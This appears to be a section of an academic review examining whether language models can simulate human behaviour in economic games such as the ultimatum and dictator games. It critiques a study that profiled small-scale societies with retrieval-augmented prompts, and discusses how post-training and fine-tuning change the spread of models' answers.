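The method begins with a Google search for what characterises a society. A program downloads the resulting pages, splits them into overlapping passages of 2,000 words and selects those most relevant to the request. A language model then uses these passages to write a profile of the society's way of life, economy, kinship, social organisation, political ideas and values. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model source material so that it does not have to rely on what it learned in training. The researchers used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to write profiles, and the published code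 limits each profile to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words.

GPT-3.5 received the profile with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe. The stake was $10, described as a day's earnings to match the stakes in the field. The researchers asked about each split from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, rather than asking how much it would give, and GPT-3.5 had to answer yes or no before explaining its choice. They repeated every question 100 times at temperature 1, which produced 19,800 answers across three roles, 11 splits and six societies.

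In the ultimatum game, the proposer said whether it would offer a particular amount, and the responder said whether it would accept one. The dictator prompt was less like the usual game, because an experimenter proposed that the player give "at most" a certain amount, and the player had to say whether it accepted. A refusal could therefore mean that the amount was too high or too low, and the prompt did not specify what would happen if the player refused.

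The study's published counts come from GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the study appeared. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for the decisions and report comparable results.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

A human proposer chooses one amount, but a simulated proposer could agree to several or to none. The simulated Machiguenga agreed to an average of 3.3 splits per full set of 11 questions, and the simulated Yanomami to 0.7. We gave every agreement equal weight to estimate a rough average offer. The table compares the simulated and human average offers as percentages of the sum. The Hadza average combines the small camps and the large camp.

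| Society | Human average | Human median in the appendix | Simulated average | Split most often agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26 | 25 | 57 | 60 |
| Hadza | 33 | 26 | 55 | 60 |
| Tsimané | 37 | 30 | 56 | 60 and 70 |
| Orma | 44 | 31 | 58 | 60 |
| Aché | 51 | 40 | 55 | 60 |

The simulated averages are all above half and lie within 4 points of each other, while the human averages span 25 points. The societies also rank in a different order. Across the five societies, the correlation between the human and simulated averages is 0.09, or slightly negative with the appendix's medians. The simulated Machiguenga agreed to offer half 56 times out of 100, compared with 29 for the simulated Aché, although the real Machiguenga made the lowest offers in the field.

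Equal weighting is only one way to turn these answers into offers, but using the most popular split leads to the same conclusion. All five simulated societies agreed most often to offer 60%, although the simulated Tsimané agreed equally often to offer 70%. In the field experiments, no human group's most common offer was that high. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated offers are higher than people's.

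The human column in the paper's appendix gives 31% as the Orma's median offer, and the text gives 31% as their mean, but the field study reported a mean of 44%.

We cannot infer from the simulated answers how widely offers would vary within a society. If we treat each agreement as an offer, the standard deviation is 17 to 20 points in each of the five societies, close to the 15 assumed earlier for people. But a single proposer willing to offer anything from 30 to 80% would produce a similar figure without any differences between individuals. To measure the spread, the researchers would have had to ask each simulated proposer for a single amount.

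### Rejections

The responders' answers are easier to compare with human data because people also accept or reject a particular offer. The table gives rejection rates in percent. For the simulation, the low-offer column averages the answers to offers of 10% and 20%.

| Society | People, all offers | People, offers of 20% or less | Simulation, low offers | Simulation, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
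| Hadza | 24 | 43 | 87 | 17 |
| Machiguenga | 5 | 10 | 54 | 43 |
| Orma | 4 | No such offers | 77 | 46 |
| Tsimané | 0 | 0 | 75 | 41 |
| Aché | 0 | 0 | 79 | 39 |

The Hadza reject low offers most often in both the simulated and the human data. This is the main human difference the simulation could have reproduced. The other rates come from ten low offers or fewer, so they don't establish an order among the Machiguenga, Tsimané and Aché. But with five societies, the simulation would put the Hadza first by chance one time in five.

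The difference is also too small in the simulation, where the rates for the Hadza and Aché are only about 8 points apart, compared with 43 points among people. González Bonorino and colleagues report that the simulated Hadza rejected low offers significantly more often than both the Tsimané and the Machiguenga, but their table, which covers offers of 10 to 30%, supports this only for the Machiguenga. The difference from the Tsimané has a p-value of 0.205, and the differences from the Orma and Aché are not significant either.

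The small size of the human samples can't explain why rejection rates were so much higher in the simulation. The real Aché accepted all 51 offers they received, most of them close to half. Eight of the offers were low, and if the real Aché had accepted low offers only 21% of the time, as the simulated Aché did, the chance of their accepting all eight would be about four in a million. The simulated Aché also rejected 39% of equal splits.

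The researchers suggest that their profiles may reflect changes since the field experiments, because people who are more involved in markets behave more like those in industrial societies. But people in industrial societies hardly ever reject an offer of half, so greater involvement in markets might explain some rejections of low offers but not frequent rejections of equal ones.

A better explanation may be that GPT-3.5 tended to reject offers in this experiment whatever the profile. Without a profile, it rejected almost every offer of half or less. González Bonorino and colleagues use these answers as a benchmark for WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. But people in those populations readily accept equal splits, so the benchmark describes the chatbot better than it describes any human group. All six profiles made GPT-3.5 accept more often, but none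 brought it close to the human acceptance rates.

Some answers seem to apply a general description of the society. One simulated Hadza responder rejected $6 out of $10 because receiving more than the proposer would go against egalitarian values, even though rejecting the offer left both with nothing. The simulated Hadza accepted equal splits 83% of the time but offers of 40% and 60% only about half the time, which also fits an egalitarian stereotype. However, they accepted offers of the whole $10 as often as equal splits, which does not fit it.

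Writers describe the Hadza as egalitarian, and the researchers' summary mentions their strong sharing ethic, but real Hadza proposers in the small camps offered only 27% on average. We would expect this contrast if the model imitated what people write about a society instead of how its members play. However, GPT-3.5's written reasons are weak evidence because it gave them after its answers.

### The pattern in the dictator game

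González Bonorino and colleagues' main claim about culture is that the simulated Machiguenga and Tsimané were more self-interested than the simulated Aché. This seems plausible, because the Machiguenga and Tsimané cooperate mainly within families, while the Aché share meat among households. The evidence is that the simulated Machiguenga agreed to give nothing 20 times out of 100 and the simulated Tsimané 21 times, compared with three times for the simulated Aché.

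But the simulated Aché also refused nearly every other proposal. They agreed to only 13 of 1,100 proposed gifts and never to an equal split, which the simulated Machiguenga accepted four times and the simulated Tsimané three times. Across all six societies, the simulated dictators agreed to 2.7% of the proposals. If every dictator had a preferred gift among the 11 options and agreed to it, the rate would be at least 9%. The low rate suggests that GPT-3.5's refusals were responses to the proposals themselves, or to how the prompt presented them, rather than choices about how much to give.

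Human ultimatum offers show the claimed pattern, but the simulated offers don't, because the simulated Machiguenga agreed to generous offers more often than the simulated Aché did. The simulation therefore reproduces the expected order only in the game for which there are no human data from either society.

The simulation reverses the contrast for the three societies with human data from the dictator game. The human figures in this table come from the study's appendix.

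| Society | Average human gift | Most common human gift | Simulation agrees to give nothing | Simulation agrees to give half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orma | 40 to 50% | 50% | 11 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Tsimané | 41% | 50% | 21 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Hadza | 20 to 30% | 0 to 10% | 7 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Among real people, the Hadza are the least generous of the three groups. In the simulation, the Hadza were the least willing to give nothing and the Tsimané were the most willing. This difference is statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is the reverse of the difference between the real groups. A simple rule that people who cooperate mainly within families are selfish towards others would produce the simulated result, but the real Tsimané don't follow that rule.

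### One profile repeated 100 times

The differences between the six sets of answers are statistically significant in all three roles. González Bonorino and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares groups while taking account of a third variable, in this case the size of the split. For each society i, the test adds up the differences between its number of agreements and the average number across the societies:

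D_i = Σ_s (a_is − ā_s),

where a_is is the number of times society i agreed to split s and ā_s is the average for that split. The further these totals are from zero, the stronger the evidence of a difference.

This test shows whether some societies say yes more often overall, but not whether they prefer different amounts. If one society always agreed to offer 20% and never any other amount, and another did the same with 80%, both would have 100 agreements, so D would be zero for both and the test would find no difference. In the actual results, the simulated Machiguenga agreed to 330 ultimatum offers, the Aché to 227 and the Yanomami to 73. The test can detect such gaps even though the most popular offer was almost the same everywhere.

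The published p-values are also too small for the test statistics reported with them. They correspond to one degree of freedom, but a comparison of six groups has five. All three results would still be significant after correction, with p-values below 0.0001, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion that the prompts produced different answers.

A more serious problem is that all 100 answers for each society are based on one profile. They give a precise measure of how GPT-3.5 responds to that text, but they aren't a sample of 100 people, or even of 100 descriptions of the society. Another search, or another draft by the same model, could produce a profile that stresses a different custom and leads to different answers. With one profile per society, we can't separate the effect of the society from the effect of the wording.

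The gap in willingness to give nothing shows how much this could matter. The simulated Machiguenga agreed 20% of the time and the Aché 3%. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of this 17-point gap is about 4.3 points, so the gap is nearly four standard errors wide. Now suppose that rewriting the profile of the same society typically changed the rate by 5 points. The standard error becomes

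√(4.3² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 8.3 points,

and the gap is only about two standard errors wide. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error could not fall below 7.1 points, because repeating a question does nothing to average out the wording of the profile. The 5 points are an assumption, which the researchers could check by generating perhaps 20 profiles of each society and comparing the variation between societies with the variation between profiles of the same one.

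The repeats cannot represent individual differences either. The prompt asks for a representative member, so a model that followed it well should give typical answers. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja write in a revised version of *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations* that they "do not model population variance" and that each simulated player is a representative agent. The experiment can therefore provide evidence that models fail to reproduce differences between societies, but little evidence about whether they reproduce differences within them.

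### Published results in the profiles

The human results have been public for many years, so they could have influenced the simulation in two ways. GPT-3.5 might have learned them during training, or the web search might have added them to the profiles. For example, if a profile included the Machiguenga's unusually low ultimatum offers from a web page, GPT-3.5 would only have to repeat a fact from the prompt.

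The search results that the researchers print for the Hadza are general descriptions from *National Geographic*, Wikipedia, a blog, a conservation charity and a radio network's report on gut bacteria. Their titles don't suggest economic experiments, but the pages themselves or the results for other societies could mention such experiments. The researchers have published the profiles, so anyone could search them for references to the games, remove those references and rerun the experiment.

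Removing those references would not remove what the model learned in training. González Bonorino and colleagues concede that their comparison does not meet a standard proposed by Ludwig and co-authors, which requires that the model's training data exclude the human results. They argue that repeating known results would still be useful if it made the simulated players more representative. That may be true for societies already studied, but it gives no reason to trust the method for a society that nobody has studied.

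Leakage is a poor explanation for most of the answers, because they are so far from the published results. If the model had drawn on the published finding that the Tsimané accepted every offer, its simulated Tsimané should not have rejected 41% of equal splits. Leakage could better explain the few answers that match the published results, such as the Hadza's high rejection rate for low offers. We can't tell whether GPT-3.5 inferred that rate from Hadza customs or reproduced the published result.

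A profile could also leak experimental results without mentioning an experiment. Researchers explained the low offers of the Machiguenga partly by their family-based economy, and later descriptions may repeat this interpretation. Calling a people independent or family-centred could then suggest selfish answers. One way to detect this would be to swap the societies' names but keep each profile's text. If the answers followed the text, the description would be responsible, and if they followed the name, the model would be using what it had already learned.

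### The Yanomami and the use of pilots

No one has played these games with the Yanomami, so the model cannot be repeating known results, but there is also nothing to compare the simulation with. The simulated Yanomami agreed to only four of 1,100 proposed gifts, made the fewest ultimatum offers and rejected 95% of low offers. Any of these results might hold for real Yanomami, but they cannot count as evidence that the method works until real Yanomami have played the games.

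The simulation's predictions are also unclear. González Bonorino and colleagues first described the Yanomami's behavior as a dictator as closest to pure self-interest. But a selfish dictator would agree to give nothing, and the simulated Yanomami refused to do so 99 times out of 100. As proposers, they most often agreed to offer 50 or 60%. In the revised paper, the researchers speculate that exchanges create lasting obligations among the Yanomami, who may refuse everything to avoid unwanted relationships. This idea is worth testing, but GPT-3.5 also refused frequently when it had no profile.

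Both versions of the paper recommend using the method to prepare experiments, but not to replace human participants. Researchers could use simulated players to improve instructions, test procedures and generate hypotheses before an expensive field trip. The revised version calls the results a proof of concept and notes two important limits. Most of the profiles' sources come from WEIRD writers, and the comparison relies on results that were already known. The researchers suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the societies themselves for the profiles. They also recommend simulating an unstudied group before running the same experiment in the field, so that the comparison uses new results.

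The method is a reasonable pilot for some of these purposes. The researchers could have learned from the almost universal refusals in the dictator game that their wording was confusing, at least to GPT-3.5. The predicted choices are less useful. Someone planning to visit the Aché would have expected them to reject four in ten equal splits, but they rejected none of the 51 offers. A method that gets known differences wrong could also mislead researchers about which differences to look for in a new society.

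### Changing the country or the language

A simpler way to vary culture is to name a country or write the prompt in another language. If a model imitates people, a prompt in Hindi should move its choices towards those of Hindi speakers. To test this properly, researchers need results from people in the same country or language group who have played the same game.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, includes the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one version of the prompt, the first player's payoff did not differ significantly between languages (p = 0.09), but the second player's did (p = 0.004). After correction for multiple comparisons, the second player's payoff in Gujarati differed from those in both English and Hindi. These tests do not compare the models with people who speak these languages, so they show that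 language affected the models' payoffs but not whether it affects people's in the same way.

Translations can also introduce differences unrelated to culture. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports large differences between languages in how often five models cooperated and how they responded to higher stakes. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the player's objective differently from the others. The paper therefore attributes the differences to the prompts as a whole and does not treat them as evidence of a cultural mechanism. The same caution applies to the language effects that Gao and co-authors found in the 11–20 game.

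*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), a study of risky choices, does have matching human participants, from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. It estimates risk aversion from their real choices and from simulated ones. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, where the researchers could compare two languages, both models were further from the participants when answering in Chinese than in English. If the models were purely imitating people, they should have been closer in Chinese, which was nearer to the participants' everyday language. But the models may work less well in Chinese, and attitudes to risk are not the same as attitudes to fairness.

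Results from surveys and personality tests are mixed. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak, 2023) compared simulated Americans and South Koreans. The simulation reproduced differences between the two countries, but its answers varied less than people's. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments changed with the language of the prompt but did not preserve the differences between countries found in large values surveys. The model's judgments were closest to those of people in WEIRD countries.

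Mohammad Atari and co-authors had earlier found a similar bias in cognitive tasks. In *Which Humans?*, models' answers were most like those of people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance weakened with cultural distance from those societies (r = −0.70). If the same is true of economic games, models should be worst at simulating the societies that González Bonorino and colleagues chose. Their results are consistent with this, but GPT-3.5 also failed to match WEIRD players when it was given no profile, so cultural distance cannot be the only problem.

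None of these studies of nationality or language compares a model's rejections in the ultimatum game with those of people from the same countries. This matters because, in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and co-authors, responders' behavior differed between regions but proposers' did not. The four-city experiment by Roth and co-authors is a suitable human comparison. A model that imitated the students in that experiment should accept low offers more readily when playing a responder in Tokyo or Jerusalem than one in Pittsburgh or Ljubljana. A researcher could test this with the original instructions in all four languages.

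## How training changes the spread of answers

In most of the experiments so far, the models' answers varied less than people's. The models may never have learned how much people differ, or they may have learned it from their training text and stopped showing it after post-training. In either case they aren't purely imitating people, but in the second case base models might still be.

### Predicting what other people would give

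A model's own choices may not show everything it has learned about people. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, therefore asked chatbots from 2023 to predict how much dictators would give, rather than play the game themselves. They gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 experiments in 12 countries and asked how many of 1,000 people living in the experiment's country would make each choice, so a single reply could describe a whole distribution. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did much worse than GPT-4. Bard, for example, mistook the dictator game for the ultimatum game.

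In the 94 standard dictator games, people gave 30.6% on average and GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. The gap was about the same in the 60 conditions from English-speaking countries (30.7% versus 42.9%). For 41 of the studies, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the distributions, shown here as percentages of dictators.

| Gift | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Half | 25.9 | 15.7 |
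| Everything | 8.5 | 21.6 |
| Any other amount | 30.9 | 40.4 |

GPT-4 predicted the right three peaks, and its distribution was, if anything, wider than the human one. The three peaks alone imply a standard deviation of at least 33 points, compared with probably about 30 for the human gifts. Part of the extra width comes from the method, because the researchers divided GPT-4's estimate evenly whenever it covered a range of gifts. When Mei and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 from the same year play as dictator, it gave $50 every time. GPT-4 had therefore learned that people differ and could describe a varied population, even though its own choices didn't vary.

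GPT-4 had not learned how often people make each choice. It predicted that more than twice as many people would give everything as actually did, although Engel's meta-analysis had been public for over a decade. Leaving out the experiments published after its training data ended made little difference.

The error was larger in eight games that also let dictators take money from the other player. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give anything and that the peak at half would shrink. But it predicted an average gift of 0.176 of the endowment, and the actual average was −0.167, so dictators took more than they gave. In English-speaking countries, the predicted average was 0.166 and the actual average was −0.168.

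GPT-4 made some of its largest errors on instructions with moral wording. One study included seven conditions labelled "social norm", each with a different term such as "should" or "appropriate". People gave 23 to 31% in these conditions, close to the 29% in the study's control condition, but GPT-4 predicted 56 to 80%. These seven conditions account for over a quarter of its total overestimate in the standard games. A model that learned mainly from what people write about proper behavior might well make this mistake. Capraro and colleagues suggest that post-training could also have made GPT-4 too optimistic, but they had no version from before post-training to compare it with.

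### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. In one condition, the model answered each question as 100 different personas. In the other, it responded to a single prompt by estimating how the population's answers would be distributed.

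The researchers measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. On this measure, a model that always offers 50 is 0.5 from the invented population. The personas' answers were on average 0.46 from the real survey results, while the descriptions were 0.22 away. Drawing the personas from the people who had actually answered each question did not reduce the distance (0.48). On questions with two to four options, three open models also did better when describing than when answering as personas.

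The personas failed mainly because each one kept giving the same answer. When Jang and colleagues asked a persona the same question 50 times, the answer never changed in 57% of cases. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the personas' answers were further from the truth (0.49) than its descriptions were (0.34).

However, an accurate description of a population is limited evidence that a model can answer as its members would. Newspapers and polling organisations publish percentages, so the model could have learned from them that 60% of people hold an opinion. In the first section's terms, this would be imitation of what people write about others.

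In a simpler test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 conversations. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was evidently using the instruction but always picking the more likely option. It could also describe the distribution correctly, but the prompt contained the numbers.

### How reward training narrows answers

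Post-training often involves rewards. Raters compare a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model so that answers the raters would prefer become more likely. They usually add a penalty for departing too far from the model they started with. If p(y) is the starting probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, the training looks for the probabilities q(y) that maximize

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)].

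The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log[q(y)/p(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for q gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Answers that raters like equally keep their relative frequencies. A reward therefore narrows the distribution only if it differs between answers, and a given difference in reward has a larger effect when β is smaller.

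Rewards may differ in a way that favours whatever is already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text regardless of its quality. They model the reward as r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y), where u is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp[(α/β) log p] equals p raised to the power α/β, the solution becomes

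q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Any positive α raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1. If the power is 3 and the offers are equally useful, the invented population's probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 become about 0.86, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.01. Sampling from the original model at a temperature of one third gives the same probabilities.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Some of this preference could be for real quality, because equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance, and a clearer answer may also be more typical. The estimates are also based on log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability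 of the whole answer. We therefore can't use them in the formula to find an actual model's power, and the power of 3 is only an illustration.

A real preference for fairness could produce an equally tall peak at equal splits. The table compares the two causes, with the second reward chosen to make equal splits equally common in both cases.

| Offer | Invented population | Typicality bias, power 3 | Reward for equal splits only |
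|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 12.4 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

A reward for equal splits and typicality bias affect the rarer offers differently. The reward leaves offers of 40 two and a half times as common as offers of 10, as in the original population, but typicality bias makes them nearly 16 times as common. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities could look for this difference. They could also raise the temperature. If typicality bias were the only cause, a temperature equal to the power would restore the original distribution exactly, whereas a reward for equal splits would leave those splits too common.

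The dictator game also helps to separate these explanations, because the most common human gift is nothing. If a base model matched the human gifts in Capraro and colleagues' table, raising its probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them would make it give nothing about 69% of the time and half about 29% of the time. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 always gave half, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation unless half was already the most common answer before post-training. It could have been, if the base model had learned from writing about fairness instead of from players' choices. Otherwise, something must have rewarded equal division. Something must also have favoured the offers above half, which narrowing can't explain. A reward of this kind would fit Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that alignment makes models normative instead of descriptive.

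### The same models before and after post-training

Jang and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing the same models before and after post-training in four families of open models. The tasks asked for a random choice, and the five target distributions were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an equal chance of each number from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target.

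| Model family | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Post-training made every model family less accurate on average, although Llama improved on the 70/30 choice. The base models already had large errors. In the first three families, each missed both of the uneven five-option targets by more than 0.20.

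Additional training in general is unlikely to have caused the decline. The developers of Qwen2.5 had trained another version of the base model to predict trillions more tokens without teaching it to follow instructions, and its distance from the targets was 0.17, slightly less than the original base model's. The researchers also added different fractions of the weight changes from post-training to the base versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. Both models moved further from the targets as the fraction grew, and this continued beyond the full change.

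OLMo-2's developers have released a version from each stage of post-training. The average distance rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. It reached 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after training with rewards for answers that a program can check. About two fifths of the increase came before any training on preferences or rewards. Mistral's distance more than doubled after post-training, which its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

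Typicality bias in raters can't explain the change during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the same log loss as the original training, so a model should come to match the example answers. If those examples mostly show one careful assistant giving one good answer to each question, a model that imitates them successfully will have a narrower distribution. The stage with the largest loss of variety may also differ between models. Other work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) found that it was supervised fine-tuning in some model families and preference training in others.

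The experiment shows that post-training concentrates a model's answers, but not that the base models' answers were humanlike. It tested random choice rather than an economic game, and its targets were not based on how often people choose each answer. People are poor at choosing at random, so even a perfect imitator of people would miss some of the targets.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared base and post-trained models in an actual economic game and got a different result. In this public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round, and every token a player contributes pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Teo tested 360 configurations of Qwen 2.5, covering six model sizes, five temperatures and other variations. Post-trained models contributed more in the first round than base models, but their first contributions varied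 about as much (estimated difference in spread −0.001, standard error 0.005).

No combination tested with the base models reproduced the distribution of the 96 human players, although the base models should have varied more if post-training had removed a human spread. Raising the temperature widened their single peak but did not create the other peaks that people produce. Mixing different settings raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. This suggests that these base models may never have learned the mixture of contributions that people make, at least in a form that the prompt could bring out.

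The study is a working draft by one researcher and covers one model family, so it can't settle the question. Its average over sizes and temperatures could hide opposite effects in different models. The base models may also have misunderstood the task, since they had no training in following instructions. The two experiments are still compatible, because a base model could succeed at Jang and colleagues' test, where the prompt usually stated the probabilities, and fail at the game, where it had to know how people choose.

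### Recovering variety with a different prompt

If post-trained models still contain information about how people vary, a prompt might bring it out. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities, and a program then chooses one. The idea is that even a model that always gives its most likely reply will produce some variety if that reply is a list. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

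Its closest test to a dictator game uses real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of a small payment to Save the Children. The language models played the person deciding whether to donate, with a persona matching the human participant. Verbalized sampling brought the donations closer to the human distribution than direct prompting did. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 of the original conversations, and larger models generally improved more. This is encouraging for economic games, but models have more opportunities to vary in a conversation than in a single choice of amount.

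In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all the answers worked about as well as a verbalized sampling prompt, which also asks for probabilities, so the probabilities may not be what helps. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. But coverage doesn't measure how well a model imitates people, because a list of every offer from 0 to 100 would cover all the possibilities without showing how often people make each one.

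Jang and colleagues also added variety to simulations that need a separate answer from each persona by changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance between the simulated and survey results from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing only spaces and punctuation had no effect. The gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the changes did more than add noise. But the added variety had a different source from the variety among people, because a persona changed its answer when the options were reordered. In an economic game, a similar method could match the overall spread without producing players who are consistently generous or selfish.

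### Fine-tuning on human answers

Training can also widen a model's answers if the new examples come from many different people. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small post-trained models and three large surveys, including the World Values Survey. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question would be identical, which they call the collision probability:

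C(p) = Σ p(y)².

In the invented population, the probability that two randomly chosen offers match is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.345. If the probabilities were cubed and rescaled to sum to 1, it would rise to 0.755, so two offers would match about 2.2 times as often. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did on the median question. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four gave matching answers about as often as the respondents on all three surveys.

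Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability between a human distribution p and a model q can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(p‖q).

A model that predicts human answers almost perfectly therefore can't have a spread of answers that is much too narrow. This supports the log-loss argument, but only for models very close to the optimum. To guarantee a gap of no more than 0.05, the average loss would have to be within 0.0025 of the lowest possible value. In the example with a power of 3, the loss is about 0.48 above that value, which allows a gap of up to 0.70, and the actual gap is 0.41.

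The same training can produce answers that vary too much. In a separate test, some models' solutions to programming problems varied more than people's before fine-tuning and others' varied less, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level. Narrow answers are common but not inevitable. Gao and colleagues also found a wide spread in GPT-3.5's requests in the 11–20 game.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers, because the measure doesn't account for which answers the model gives. For example, offers of 90, 80, 70 and 60 with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 would match the invented population perfectly on this measure. The surveys also test whether a model can learn the spread of a population that supplied its training data, which is easier than imitating a new population.

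Training a separate version of a model for each group may preserve more variety than prompting with a persona. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a system with a separate fine-tuned module for each group, such as liberals, Germans and people over 30. For each group, the personas gave the same answer every time on 6 to 17 of the 193 survey questions, and the modules did so on 0 to 7. Across all ten groups, the totals were 98 for personas and 25 for modules. These counts capture only the most extreme narrowing, so the modules' answers to other questions could still vary too little.

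Some studies have tested fine-tuned models on new questions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites work by Kolluri and co-authors, who trained models on responses from past social science experiments. The trained models' answers were 36% better aligned with human distributions than the original model's, and 15% better than GPT-4o's. This improvement could come from more accurate averages, a more accurate spread, or both. Skobelev and colleagues cite another study in which fine-tuning on 1,000 survey records made a model's answers to other surveys more realistic overall.

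The evidence from economic games is less encouraging. In the 11–20 game, Centaur, the model trained on many psychology experiments, gave varied answers, but they didn't match people's. GPT-4o matched people's answers only after training on the original choices. Similarly, decision models often spread their answers over the wrong options.

The data from small-scale societies would allow a stricter test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on individual choices from all but one of the societies and give it only an ethnographic description of the society left out. If the model reproduced both the average and the spread of offers there, it would have learned something general about how people vary. Repeating the test for each society would show whether any success was luck.

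### Whether capable models reason their way to one answer

Another possible explanation for narrow answers is that capable models work out the best choice and give it each time. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo writes a person's decision as y_strategic + δ, where y_strategic is the choice that classical theory recommends and δ is the departure caused by people's limited ability to calculate. A language model would produce only y_strategic, because it can retrieve the solution from textbooks. People differ in how they depart from the theory, so removing δ would also remove most of the spread.

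Some results support this. Teo quotes an earlier study by Kitadai and co-authors in which simulated ultimatum players with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to human results. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, R1-Distill's responses followed the payoffs more closely than people's probably would. In Saxena and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Sol was further from the human distribution than the smaller Luna was.

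But models often settle on an answer that isn't the theoretical solution, so a narrow spread need not come from correct reasoning. GPT-4's equal splits as dictator are one example. Teo's own survey of earlier comparisons lists some models that were fairer than people and others that were closer to theory, which are opposite departures from human behavior in games about dividing money. In Teo's other study, the largest Qwen 2.5 model guessed 44.44 in the beauty contest at every temperature, although the theoretical solution is zero and the human average is about 37.

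Capability also can't explain the difference between a base model and its post-trained version in Jang and colleagues' experiment. Both versions have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining text, and choosing A or B at random needs no strategic reasoning. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before choosing reduced its average distance from the target only from 0.52 to 0.43. Reasoning helped Qwen3.5-4B much more in Saxena and colleagues' study, though the model's sampling settings also changed.

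Better reasoning could make a model's choices more consistent with a given preference. A capable model that preferred equal division, for example, would give half in every dictator game. But people who understand the game still give different amounts, because they care about the other player to different degrees. To reproduce that spread, a model would have to adopt different preferences in different runs, and reasoning more accurately from the same preferences would not help.
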